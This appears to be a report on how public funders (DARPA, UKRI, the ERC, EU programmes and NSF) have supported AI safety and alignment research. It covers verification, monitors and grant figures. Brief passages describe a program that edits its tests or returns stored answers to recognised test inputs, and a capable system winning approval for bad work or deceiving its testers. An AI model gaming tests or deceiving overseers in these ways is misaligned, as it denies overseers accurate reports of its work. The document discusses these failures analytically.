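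The proof starts from the last reading that did not trigger the brakes. That reading was above 19 metres, so the true distance was above 17. The vehicle travels at most 2 metres before the brakes respond and 10 more before it stops, which leaves it more than 5 metres from the obstacle. No amount of road testing could establish this as firmly, because the proof covers every possible approach at that speed if its assumptions hold.

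The weak assumption is that the neural network's estimate is never off by more than 2 metres. Engineers can't prove this for every picture of an obstacle, because nobody has a formal definition of "a picture of an obstacle". They can prove narrower properties, for instance that slightly changing the brightness of the pixels in one particular picture can't move the estimate by more than half a metre. For the 2-metre limit, they have to rely on testing. If 3,000 representative pictures produce no error above 2 metres, the engineers can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one picture in a thousand. At ten pictures a second, that could still mean an error every couple of minutes.

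This is why Assured Autonomy included monitors. One monitor might compare the camera's estimate with radar and brake when the two differ. Another could detect fog, which makes the pictures unlike those in training, and cut the speed to 5 metres per second. At that speed the vehicle needs 3.5 metres to react and stop, so if it still brakes at a reading of 19 metres, it can tolerate an error of 10.5 metres. Engineers collect the proof, the test results and the assumptions in an "assurance case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. DARPA wanted tools that would re-evaluate this argument while the vehicle was running, so that fog, for example, would weaken the claim about the camera.

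### Properties that nobody can write down

A parked vehicle satisfies the distance rule, so the engineers will add a rule that it must reach its destination. They may then discover that it can satisfy both rules while forcing a cyclist into a ditch from six metres away. They can forbid that too. For a delivery vehicle on known roads, the list of rules may eventually be good enough, because engineers know the main ways vehicles do harm and the vehicle does not search for new ones.

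The program that edits its tests is a harder case. Its owners can forbid it to change the test files, and a verifier could prove that it never does, but the program might still recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. The owners want software that does what its users need, and no formula expresses that for software in general.

Another advantage of the distance rule is that someone can check the network's estimate with a tape measure. No comparable instrument exists for checking whether a general AI system did what people wanted. Developers mostly have to rely on human approval, and a capable system may be able to win approval for bad work. If it can, a proof that approval will always stay high would not show that the system does what people want.

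Specifications can still limit the damage done by a program with a bad goal. For example, engineers can write, monitor and sometimes prove the property "this program never opens a network connection". Research on confinement, which the 2016 national plan called for, could draw directly on Assured Autonomy's methods, but it would not change the program's goal.

### CLARA

DARPA has continued with this approach. In a 2022 call it asked for systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies rules of logic to explicit statements. A later programme, SABER, is meant to test the robustness of battlefield AI by attacking it. The agency has also moved somewhat towards values. Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024) reported that its budget request for 2025 included highly autonomous AI that follows the Defense Department's ethics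 principles. Those principles are again a written standard that someone else has supplied.

The most ambitious attempt to build proofs into AI is Grosof's DARPA programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering. *CLARA* (2026) criticises the industry's habit of attaching external reasoning tools to a large language model as a weak way to provide safeguards. The programme's teams are to build logic into the learning system itself, so that it can support each conclusion with a proof that a person can read. Grosof cites his own 2015 pilot on a US banking regulation, which used logical rules to check compliance and show the reasoning. The pilot was a favourable case because regulators had already written the rules.

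The programme moves quickly by the standards of civilian grants. DARPA published the call on 10 February 2026 and, after an extension, set a deadline of 17 April and an expected start of 22 June (DARPA, 2026). It used a "Disruption Opportunity", a type of call that lets the agency investigate new concepts rapidly, according to G2Xchange (2025), a site that tracks government contracts. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) caps each award at $2 million over two years. Language models are within the programme's scope, but teams must pay for computing out of their award and DARPA will not give them access to a model, so they are likely to work on small systems or openly available models.

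CLARA goes beyond the distance rule because it includes learning rules from data, and teams may not assume that the rules will be supplied. A proof then shows that a conclusion follows from the learned rules, which may be wrong about what people want. Such mistakes are easier to find in readable rules than in the weights of a neural network. Grosof requires explanations that users can follow step by step and wants subject experts to be able to edit the system's knowledge directly.

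Grosof illustrates the military use with a distance rule of his own, "don't target if too close to school bus". One prospective applicant asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before the target area may include a school bus. DARPA replied that the programme focuses on conclusions that come with probabilities and information about them, such as upper and lower bounds. Such a system might prove that the probability lies between 60% and 80%, but it can't prove whether 70% is enough, because that is a decision about how much risk to children is acceptable.

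In a war, the rules of engagement and the chain of command are supposed to settle such questions, so DARPA can reasonably leave those questions out of a research programme. That division gets harder to maintain as a system takes on more varied work, because it will face choices for which nobody has set a threshold. Grosof lists "robustly follows intent" among CLARA's potential future benefits, but none of the programme's six metrics measures it. The closest, on reliability, scores decisions against known correct answers.

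## UK public funding before the AI Safety Institute

By 2016 Britain had three university centres known for studying the risks of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at Cambridge in 2012, followed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016. British officials had experts nearby to ask about alignment, and the government said in a 2021 strategy that it took the problem seriously. But charities and private donors paid for most of the centres' work, and the research councils' main safety programmes were about trustworthy AI.

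### Who paid for the centres

FHI's first money came from James Martin, a writer on technology whose donations created what is now the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's researchers, reports in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the school gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers' shared models of catastrophes could endanger the industry. Individual donors gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg attributes 60% of the funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors.

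That split can't be complete. FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, had European Union funding, and in 2015 the Future of Life Institute granted FHI researchers $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that most of FHI's budget, then about £1 million a year, came from academic grants. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "academic grants" includes grants from charities. Open Philanthropy listed FHI's other funders as the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust, several individuals and the European Research Council. Of these, only the European Research Council is a public body, and its €2 million grant was for a project on decision-making under radical uncertainty.

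Open Philanthropy soon became FHI's largest funder. It gave £1.6 million in 2017, and in 2018 it recommended awards of up to £13.4 million over three years, about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and individual donors had given in the previous eleven years. Sandberg reports that much of the second grant went unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring. From 2018 onwards, FHI would have had the same difficulty spending a grant from a British research council. It closed in April 2024.

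At Cambridge, CSER began with seed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gifts from two other private donors. It also applied to the European Research Council for a grant called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Reviewers ranked the proposal highly, but the council did not select it in the final round. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder, then awarded $2.7 million for a similar programme of work from 2015 to 2018, according to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*.

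The Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity, gave CSER a five-year grant for 2019 to 2024, and philanthropists gave matching gifts. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked ten funders by name, none of them a research council. The list is only moderate evidence that CSER had no council money, because a letter of thanks to benefactors might leave out a grant won in competition.

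The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that supports academic research, funded the creation of the third centre, which is named after it. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the award. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, adds that the grant was for ten years and that Cambridge would lead the centre, with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. That is about £1 million a year among four universities.

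| Centre | Funder | Kind of funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | University school with a private endowment | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 |
| FHI | Amlin | Company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| FHI | Individuals | Private | £0.76 million | before 2016 |
| FHI | Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit | $1.8 million | from 2015 |
| FHI | European Research Council | Public (EU) | €2 million | under way by 2017 |
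| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Private | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Private | up to £13.4 million | three years from 2018 |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Charity | $2.7 million | 2015–2018 |
| CSER | Isaac Newton Trust and private donors | Mostly charities | not published | 2019–2024 |
| Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | Charity | £10 million | ten years from 2015 |

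The only public money mentioned in these accounts came from European programmes. Some British public money probably reached the centres indirectly, because the government helps universities pay the overheads of charity-funded research.

Sandberg argues that academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline. FHI had none of these at the start. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Someone at FHI complained online at the time that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots". The complaint was part of an appeal to potential donors for unrestricted money, so its author had a reason to stress the drawbacks of academic grants. But it is consistent with Sandberg's account of the human enhancement project, in which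 the researchers produced what the European grant required and used the project to protect their work on the questions they really cared about.

Much of the centres' work was philosophy, strategy or policy, which a council that funds computer science would have been unlikely to sponsor. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 Open Philanthropy still thought FHI's proficiency in machine learning "somewhat limited", though it expected recent recruits to help. CSER also worked on biological risks, climate change and species loss. Britain was unusually good at explaining why alignment mattered, but few people in its universities did the technical work, so the scarcity of public funding is less surprising than it first appears.

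### A programme that began as a suggestion

UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) let researchers propose whole new programmes through its "Big Ideas" scheme. Anyone with a suitable idea filled in a form, and council staff could develop the proposal and bring in other people. EPSRC's *Big Ideas submitter guidance* (2020) warned that proposers might get no funding themselves, since even if an idea led to a funding call, they would have to compete for the money like everybody else.

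EPSRC used submitted ideas to bid for extra government funds. According to UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative*, one submission grew into the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and secured £33 million from the Strategic Priorities Fund, a government fund for research across several disciplines. Alignment researchers could in principle have used the same route, but EPSRC would have had to choose their proposal over others and then win money for it. No alignment proposal to the scheme seems to be on the public record, so it is unclear whether EPSRC rejected one or never received any.

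The programme had a hub and several research nodes. The hub opened in June 2020 at the University of Southampton, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham as partners. It received £12 million, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) puts the figure at £11.7 million, of which £4 million was for small starter projects.

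The call for the nodes had appeared in December 2019. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), a notice for its staff, gives a budget of up to £20.5 million for seven nodes, about £3 million each over 42 months. The lead applicant had to be an academic at lecturer level or equivalent, from any discipline UKRI supports. Philosophers at Oxford and Cambridge could therefore have applied if they held suitable posts.

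UKRI announced six nodes:

- functionality, at Bristol
- governance and regulation, at Edinburgh
- resilience, at York
- trust, at Heriot-Watt
- verifiability, at Leicester
- security, at Lancaster

In a later call, UKRI offered up to £3 million for as many as four projects on responsibility for autonomous systems. The sum matches the funding for one node, so these projects probably replaced the seventh node.

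In 2021 slides, the TAS Hub claimed that the programme was the world's largest research programme on trustworthy AI and autonomous systems, with more than 130 researchers at over 20 universities. Its £33 million over four years averaged a little over £8 million a year, several times what McAleese estimates all academic sources together gave to alignment.

The programme's definition of autonomous systems did not exclude alignment research. It covered software as well as machines that learn, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. Anna Angus-Smyth, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, wanted these systems to be safe and reliable and to "operate in line with human values".

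The stated applications, which included finance, defence, healthcare, driverless vehicles and devices in the home, suggest a focus on nearer-term problems. Angus-Smyth also said that more trustworthy systems would face fewer barriers to adoption, and the business minister, Nadhim Zahawi, called the programme essential for public confidence in automated cars. Each of these systems has a fairly specific job, and UKRI wanted them to function "as expected for their purpose". Researchers could work on that without asking how a machine comes to have the right purpose. The same was true of DARPA's work on assured autonomy.

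### What the security node studied

The Lancaster node is an example of such research that came close to alignment but remained separate from it. It studied networked systems that combine AI with physical machines, according to Istanbul Technical University's project page, *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*. Conventional security methods suit systems whose surroundings and uses are known in advance, so the investigators wanted new methods for systems where these keep changing.

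In an invented example, a fleet of delivery drones share their positions by radio. An attacker transmits a false position for one drone, and the others swerve to avoid a collision that was never going to happen. A simple defence is to compare each reported position with what nearby drones can see. But the fleet may add new drone models, move to a city where tall buildings block the view, or start flying at night. The defence has to keep working through these changes, or at least detect when it no longer works.

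Here the problem is an attacker, and everybody agrees on what the drones should do. An alignment failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose every landing pad in the drones' training was an orange square, and the drones learned to land on orange squares rather than on landing pads. In the new city, one of them lands perfectly on a roofer's orange tarpaulin. The drone flew well but towards the wrong target, and its owners would not have discovered the error while every orange square was a landing pad.

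Research on changing surroundings could help with both failures. A monitor that recognises an unfamiliar city might make the drone ask for help before it lands. But to find the fault itself, researchers would have to investigate which target the drone had learned, which is a different question from how to keep intruders out. The node's summary concerns security, so any of its researchers who studied learned goals would have been going beyond their main task.

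### Doctoral centres and Responsible AI UK

UKRI also funded a doctoral centre in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London and Imperial College London opened in 2019. The centre specialised in symbolic AI, whose readable rules make a system easier to verify but are less obviously suited to large neural networks.

The centre's subject did not exclude general systems, and better verification could benefit future ones. Doctoral students also have some choice of thesis topic, so a centre with a broad theme may have produced some alignment research that its description doesn't mention, though confirming this would require reading the theses.

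EPSRC has continued to fund doctoral centres in this area. The University of York records £8.05 million from the council for a centre on safe AI that runs from 2024 to 2032. The same record lists a talk and a webinar on existential risk by the philosopher Tom Stoneham in May 2026. These events are weak evidence of what the students research, but they suggest that existential risk has become a respectable subject in a publicly funded centre.

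UKRI's next large programme after Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was Responsible AI UK. In June 2023 UKRI awarded £31 million for it to a group of universities, again led by Southampton. King's College London's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) says the programme aims to find out what responsible and trustworthy AI is, how to develop it, how to build it into existing systems and how it will affect society. One of the King's researchers, Sana Khareghani, said the programme would showcase British advances in "AI safety research and application", though its stated aims did not include alignment.

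The programme's main grants are more informative than its aims. Gopal Ramchurn, who had led the earlier hub, ran the new programme too, and said that he and his colleagues had chosen projects on the most pressing challenges from rapid advances in AI. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes three projects of about £3.5 million each:

- A project from Northumbria University studies uncertainty in AI tools for police and courts, where an error in one part of the system can lead to a wrongful conviction in another.
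- A project from Queen Mary University of London deals with the limits of large language models in medicine and law.
- A project from the University of Glasgow is building tools that let people without a technical background check AI systems for bias and invented information.

General systems were in scope by then, since a large language model can do many kinds of task. But the researchers studied these models in particular uses, such as summarising a court case, and mainly looked for faults that users already encounter, like invented legal precedents. An alignment researcher might ask whether the model presents a weak summary as a good one because its training rewarded answers that people liked, and whether a more capable successor would do this more convincingly. The published descriptions of the three projects don't include these questions, and none of the projects focuses on future systems.

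Responsible AI UK is poor evidence that Britain was funding alignment research under another name. Its subjects overlap less with alignment than those of the Lancaster node, which at least concerned how autonomous systems behave in unforeseen conditions. There are still good reasons to fund its work, because courts and hospitals were already adopting AI tools, and mistakes can ruin lives long before any AI system matches human abilities.

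### The proposals and the strategy of 2021

The strongest British request for public money came in June 2021, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). *Future Proof* set out what the government should do about extreme risks, defined as high-impact threats with global reach. Several contributors worked at FHI or CSER, so charities had paid for much of the expertise behind the request, and the contributors' own field stood to gain from the funding.

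They warned that a human-level AI whose objectives differ from those of humans would pose an extreme risk. For research, they asked for two things:

- £35 million a year for a pool of computing power, free of charge to people working on AI safety, security and alignment or on socially useful applications
- further investment in AI safety research and development, with no sum attached in the summary

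The first proposal would have cost more each year than Trustworthy Autonomous Systems received in total. It was also the more original of the two, because it addressed a need that an ordinary university grant would struggle to meet. Alignment would have shared the pool with the other uses, so only part of the £35 million can count as a request for alignment funding.

In an accompanying article, *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, Haydn Belfield of CSER and the consultant Tildy Stokes asked by name for more British funding of alignment and interpretability. They defined both subjects clearly enough that a UKRI official could have written a call for proposals on them with little extra work.

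The UK government's ten-year plan for AI, the *National AI Strategy* (September 2021), promised to establish functions within six to twelve months to monitor developments in AI safety. It also promised that the government would, in the longer term, work with leading researchers on how the public sector could help prevent catastrophic risks. Near the end, it says that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, which was unusually direct for a national government at the time.

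The commitments that followed were mostly about assessment. The Office for AI, a small unit in central government, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including a review of the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. The UK government wrote that its new National AI Research and Innovation Programme would support safety research through an "emphasis on AI theory" and support governance by developing new capabilities around "trustworthiness, acceptability, adoptability, and transparency". The strategy does not set a budget for alignment research or promise a call for research proposals.

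*Future Proof* may have influenced the passage on non-aligned AI. Ord and colleagues wrote it partly with the forthcoming strategy in mind, and the two documents appeared less than four months apart. Sandberg reports that a minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favourably in a speech. But ministers had many other advisers on AI, and the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish their influence from the think tank's.

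UKRI does not appear to have opened a dedicated call for alignment research between the publication of the National AI Strategy in September 2021 and the end of 2022. The first large sum for safety in the most capable models went to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and set up outside the research councils.

Part of the reason is probably how Britain divides responsibility for science. Ministers set budgets and broad priorities but by long convention leave the choice of projects to the councils. The Office for AI could call a risk serious, but it could not make EPSRC fund research on it. The government could have added money for such research, as it did for autonomous systems through the Strategic Priorities Fund. But EPSRC already had a proposal from researchers to put forward for autonomous systems, while for alignment the government had a general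 statement of concern and a think tank's recommendations.

### Individual grants

An alignment project could also have won money outside these programmes, in one of UKRI's open competitions. UKRI publishes its awards in a searchable database, Gateway to Research, but nobody seems to have published a count of those on alignment. The search terms suited to NSF's database would also work here, though someone would again have to read the abstracts.

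UKRI puts its whole portfolio of AI research and innovation at £1 billion. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Responsible AI UK account for £64 million, or about 6% of the portfolio if it includes both. Their descriptions support the claim that UKRI had no alignment programme, but contain little information about the other 94%, which could include individual alignment projects. Even a thousandth of the portfolio would be £1 million, as much as FHI spent in a year before Open Philanthropy's large grants.

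## The European Research Council and EU research programmes

The European Research Council (ERC) lets researchers choose their subjects, so they could propose alignment research without a dedicated call. The ERC funded little of this work because either few researchers proposed it or few of their proposals succeeded. The EU also runs directed programmes, in which the European Commission chooses the subjects. Before 2023 the Commission mostly described its AI topics in terms of trustworthy AI.

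### Who could win a grant

The ERC had four main types of grant before 2023.

| Grant | Who could apply | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Researchers two to seven years after their doctorate | €1.5 million over five years |
| Consolidator | Researchers seven to twelve years after their doctorate | €2 million over five years |
| Advanced | Established research leaders | €2.5 million over five years |
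| Synergy | Teams of two to four principal investigators | €10 million over six years |

Scientific excellence was the only criterion, but panels applied it to the applicant as well as the idea. They read a CV and a list of past achievements alongside the research plan, and for an Advanced Grant they expected a strong record over the previous ten years. Few alignment researchers had such a record, because the field was new, much of its work appeared on web forums or in reports from nonprofits, and hardly any universities had a professor who specialised in it.

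Starting Grants were a more realistic option, and were also the most common type among the ERC's AI projects, according to SwissCore's *Measuring the ERC's impact on AI Research*. A young machine learning researcher with a few good papers could have proposed work on alignment. But the applicant needed a doctorate and a European host institution, which ruled out many people already working on the problem.

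Defenders of the ERC argue that researchers will find important problems without direction. Silicon Republic's *ERC maps out the 6,707 research projects it funded under Horizon 2020* quotes one who said the projects refuted the view that researchers tackle practical matters only when told to. Alignment looks like a counterexample, but so few people worked on it that even perfectly fair panels would have funded very little alignment research.

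### How many alignment grants to expect

The European Research Council (ERC) funded 1,048 projects from 2007 to 2022 that developed, used or studied AI, according to its *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*. They made up about 7% of all ERC projects and cost about €2.01 billion, an average of €1.9 million each. AI's share of new projects has exceeded 10% every year since 2015, and it reached nearly 15% in 2021.

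This count is broad. It includes 238 projects in health and 219 in the green transition, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024). Another ERC analysis, summarised in the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague's *Analysis of Horizon 2020 research funding*, covered 6,707 projects from 2014 to 2020. It classed one in ten as digital transition and half of those as AI, or 5% of the total. That is at most half the share in the broader count for most of the same years. The difference is probably due to projects that used AI as a tool to study something else.

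Leech's figures of about 110 alignment researchers and at least 84,000 academics working on AI give a ratio of about one in 760. If the ERC had funded alignment in that proportion, roughly one or two of its 1,048 AI projects over sixteen years would have been on alignment. Even at that rate, the probability of it funding none would have been at least a quarter.

The expected number of grants was probably even lower, because many of those 110 people worked outside Europe or outside universities, and the field was smaller before 2020. But the ERC says it wants ambitious research at the frontiers of knowledge, so researchers in a new field might have hoped for more than their proportional share. The calculation doesn't show whether ERC panels reward novelty, which is a question for studies of grant review, or why so few of the other academics moved into alignment. It shows only that a near absence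 of grants is weak evidence that the panels were hostile.

Individual funding decisions provide little further evidence, because only two well-documented proposals came close to the subject, and neither was for technical research on alignment. CSER's proposal lost in the final round, and Nick Bostrom's won funding.

### Bostrom's grant

Bostrom applied in the 2014 call for Advanced Grants. CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution*, an entry in the EU's database of research projects, gives the project's title as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats". The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) and FHI both used "Ethical" in place of "Environmental". The grant was €2,066,976, and the project was planned to run from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2020, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Uncertainty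 and Precaution*, a copy of the EU's open data. The project probably ran about six months longer, since its last reporting period ended in March 2021.

Bostrom wanted to improve on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until scientists understand it better. According to CORDIS, he objected that the research needed to resolve the uncertainty can itself be dangerous, as when scientists make a virus more infectious to study it. He also objected that many decisions depend more on moral questions, such as what people owe future generations, than on the remaining scientific ones.

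His team planned to combine voting theory with work on moral uncertainty. In a simple version, each moral theory gets votes in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the votes determine the policy. The team would then add methods for dealing with missing evidence and test the result on three cases: geoengineering, biotechnology that could also be used as a weapon, and machine intelligence. They later replaced geoengineering with information hazards, the risks of spreading dangerous knowledge.

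If the three cases had shared the whole grant equally, machine intelligence would have received just under €140,000 a year. The real figure could have been lower, because the grant also paid for the general theory. CORDIS lists 14 publications for the grant, four of which have AI in their titles. One is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which suggests that advanced AI might develop as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Another publication, on decision theory, had a co-author from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest alignment groups. The team also held a workshop on value alignment in advanced AI, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*.

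European public money therefore supported some alignment research before 2023, but only as a small part of a broader philosophy project. That breadth may have helped Bostrom win the grant. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the grant would let his team continue their work on existential risk, while the proposal itself addressed a principle that lawyers and environmental policymakers already debated. An applicant proposing only alignment research would have had more trouble finding reviewers who knew the subject.

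### Verifying neural networks

The ERC also funded computer scientists who wanted proofs about how neural networks behave. In the 2018 call, Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford won an Advanced Grant for a project called FUN2MODEL. The grant was worth €2.4 million over five years and was one of 222 in a €540 million round, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced*.

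One of the project's methods finds a set of inputs for which a network is certain to give an acceptable output. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tiny network recognises a stop sign whenever this score is zero or more:

score = 0.3 − max(0, x − 0.5)

Here x measures the glare in a picture, from 0 to 1. The network is right up to x = 0.8, but that limit would be harder to find in a large network, which has thousands of bends like the one at 0.5. The researchers' method replaces the bent line with a simpler one that never overestimates the score, such as 0.3 − 0.5x in this example. This line stays at or above zero up to x = 0.6, so the researchers can prove that the network is right for at least 60% of the range. If they split the range at 0.5 and treat each half separately, they can prove it for the full 80%. They can stop at any point and still have a valid result, and more computing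 time usually improves it.

Such a proof is useful for a road sign because people agree on the correct answer. Some of the project's other work went beyond such proofs. CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* describes a study of trust in which people played a game against a bot that ran on the team's model of human reasoning. Kwiatkowska's team also wanted to account for the preferences and goals behind people's decisions, which brings the project fairly close to value learning.

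The project's ultimate aim, according to its CORDIS entry, is "provably robust and beneficial AI". In its announcement, Oxford referred to progress towards "strong" AI, meaning AI that matches human intelligence. If the proposal used similar language, that did not deter the panel. But Kwiatkowska was a leading figure in verification, and her team built on software it had developed over many years, a record that a newcomer with the same ambitions would have lacked.

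A later ERC grant, VeriDeL, funds work on verifying larger networks. According to CORDIS, one reason for the work is that a vehicle's navigation system needs strong guarantees against "catastrophic mistakes". These are reliability failures, such as crashes, and the project does not aim to find out whether a capable system has learned the wrong goal.

Bostrom's and Kwiatkowska's grants total about €4.5 million, or 0.2% of the ERC's AI spending up to 2022. The ERC may also have made other grants closer to alignment. CORDIS assigns projects to fields of science by a partly automatic process, and its entry for FUN2MODEL has no field, so a search by field would miss it. Overlooking one grant would matter in so small a field, because an average ERC AI grant, spread over five years, is nearly €400,000 a year, while McAleese's guess for all academic alignment funding outside the private donors is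 about $1 million.

### Trustworthy AI as a funding vocabulary

In the EU's directed programmes, the Commission publishes a list of topics and groups of universities, companies and other organisations compete for each. It could have made alignment a topic without waiting for a researcher to propose it. What it had instead was a definition of trustworthy AI. An expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019 that set out seven requirements:

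- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Alignment research could have fitted under the requirements for oversight or safety. The guidelines mentioned possible longer-term concerns only briefly, and noted that many people considered general AI or superintelligence unrealistic. An official who used the seven requirements as a checklist would have had no separate reason to ask for research on the goals of advanced systems.

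The EU soon began funding research that used this vocabulary. In 2020, the Commission began funding four networks of AI excellence centres through its Horizon 2020 research programme, with about €50 million in total. One of these, TAILOR, focused on the "foundations of trustworthy AI" and tried to combine machine learning with logical reasoning. Its main topics included explainability, safety and robustness, fairness, accountability and privacy, which closely match the guidelines.

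This way of thinking predated the guidelines. Kwiatkowska had promised "safety, robustness and fairness" in the 2018 ERC call, and DARPA and NSF were already funding similar subjects. The guidelines' main effect was probably to give European officials and applicants a shared list of terms, which was still in use five years later. In *Explainable and Robust AI*, a 2024 call topic on CORDIS, the Commission wanted AI that was robust, safe, reliable, explainable and fair, and "aligned with rights and obligations" in Europe.

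"Aligned" here means that a system complies with the law. The European Research Council's *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026) uses the word in the same sense to describe the ERC's medical projects. A search of EU documents for "aligned" will therefore find many projects that have little to do with alignment research.

The project VALAWAI, supported by the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for breakthrough technology, came closer. Its researchers wanted AI systems to take account of human values in applications including medical decisions and robots that might manipulate people. The Council's *VALAWAI* calls the alignment of AI with human values one of the most urgent challenges in technology and claims that the work would have been impossible without this funding. That claim comes from the funder's own publicity, but few other public funders supported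 such projects. The project's CORDIS entry again justifies the work on the grounds that Europe's AI will be more competitive if it is reliable, explainable "and hence trustworthy".

The same pattern appears in a doctoral network that studies how to align large language models with human values. Its CORDIS entry lists explainability and fairness as the foundations of its approach and describes uses in education, mental health and news. Such projects count as alignment research in a broad sense, but they are less informative about what would happen if a model were capable enough to deceive its testers.

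### Calls on general-purpose AI

The Commission moved closer to the concerns of alignment researchers in 2025, with a call topic on general-purpose AI, its term for models that can do many kinds of task. In CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, it asked for research on one or more of three subjects:

- how to predict and identify abilities that emerge unexpectedly in a model
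- how to assess abilities that matter economically or could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems
- how to use interpretability to find out what produces such abilities

The Commission wanted the new tests to cover "alignment with human values" as well as reliability and fairness, and to help its AI Office enforce the EU's AI Act. The call covered ways to measure models but not ways to train them to have the right goals. Measurement is still a large part of alignment research, because developers can't correct a bad goal they haven't detected.

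The budget was €7 million, enough for two projects. *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a page from the applicant-advice network Ideal-ist, gives the results for this topic and one on better ways to train general-purpose AI, both from the same call.

| | Assessing general-purpose AI | Training general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €7 million | €30 million |
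| Proposals submitted | 28 | 22 |
| Proposals above the quality threshold | 20 | 14 |
| Money those proposals requested | €75.2 million | €202.1 million |
| Proposals scoring at least 14 out of 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Proposals funded | 2 | 2 |

The Commission offered more than four times as much for training as for assessment, although assessment attracted more proposals and more of the highest scores. Five assessment proposals scored at least 14 out of 15 but did not make the funding list. The whole call had only 20 winners from 500 proposals, so the assessment topic was not unusually hard to win. The scores show that by late 2025 Europe had more good applicants for this kind of work than the topic's budget could fund. They are weak evidence about the years before 2023, when far fewer researchers were studying such models.

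In 2026 the Commission put more emphasis on building advanced AI in Europe. In January it opened two calls worth €307.3 million. ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) describes the larger call as supporting trustworthy AI services and Europe's strategic autonomy. One topic was for AI agents, which CORDIS's *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors* defines as systems that can plan, use tools and act on their own to achieve goals from high-level instructions. Such a system may misinterpret its instructions, so an applicant would have had good reason to include some alignment research.

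A month later the Commission launched a competition to train a European frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says that the Commission will fund a single project. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU body that runs shared supercomputers, the model must have the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns in training. The Commission also wants a frontier model optimised to act as an agent, a further topic in the 2027 part of its programme. CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* lists "strengthening safety" among the aims, along with saving energy and coping with limited computing power.

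## Did review panels and grant timetables keep alignment out?

Some alignment researchers thought NSF grants were hardly worth pursuing because reviewers might not understand the problem, a decision could take more than six months, and established professors seemed to have better chances than newcomers. If they were right, NSF's procedures could have kept alignment research out even though no official had decided against it.

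### One proposal, from 2019 to 2023

A young professor of computer science at an American university wants to know when a trained system ends up with a goal its developers did not intend, like the drones that learned to land on orange squares. In the summer of 2019 she plans to train several hundred small programs to find the exit in simulated buildings where the exit always has a green door. She will then move the green door away from the exit, count how many programs go to the door instead of the exit, and test which changes in training reduce that number.

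She first has to choose a programme. NSF has no call for proposals on alignment, so she applies to the open competition, probably through the Robust Intelligence programme, which covers much of AI despite its name. A small project there can receive up to $500,000 over three years, enough for one or two doctoral students and part of her summer salary.

Her project description can be up to 15 pages. Reviewers judge it on intellectual merit, which is its potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which are its benefits to society. As part of intellectual merit, they consider whether the plan is sound and whether she can carry it out.

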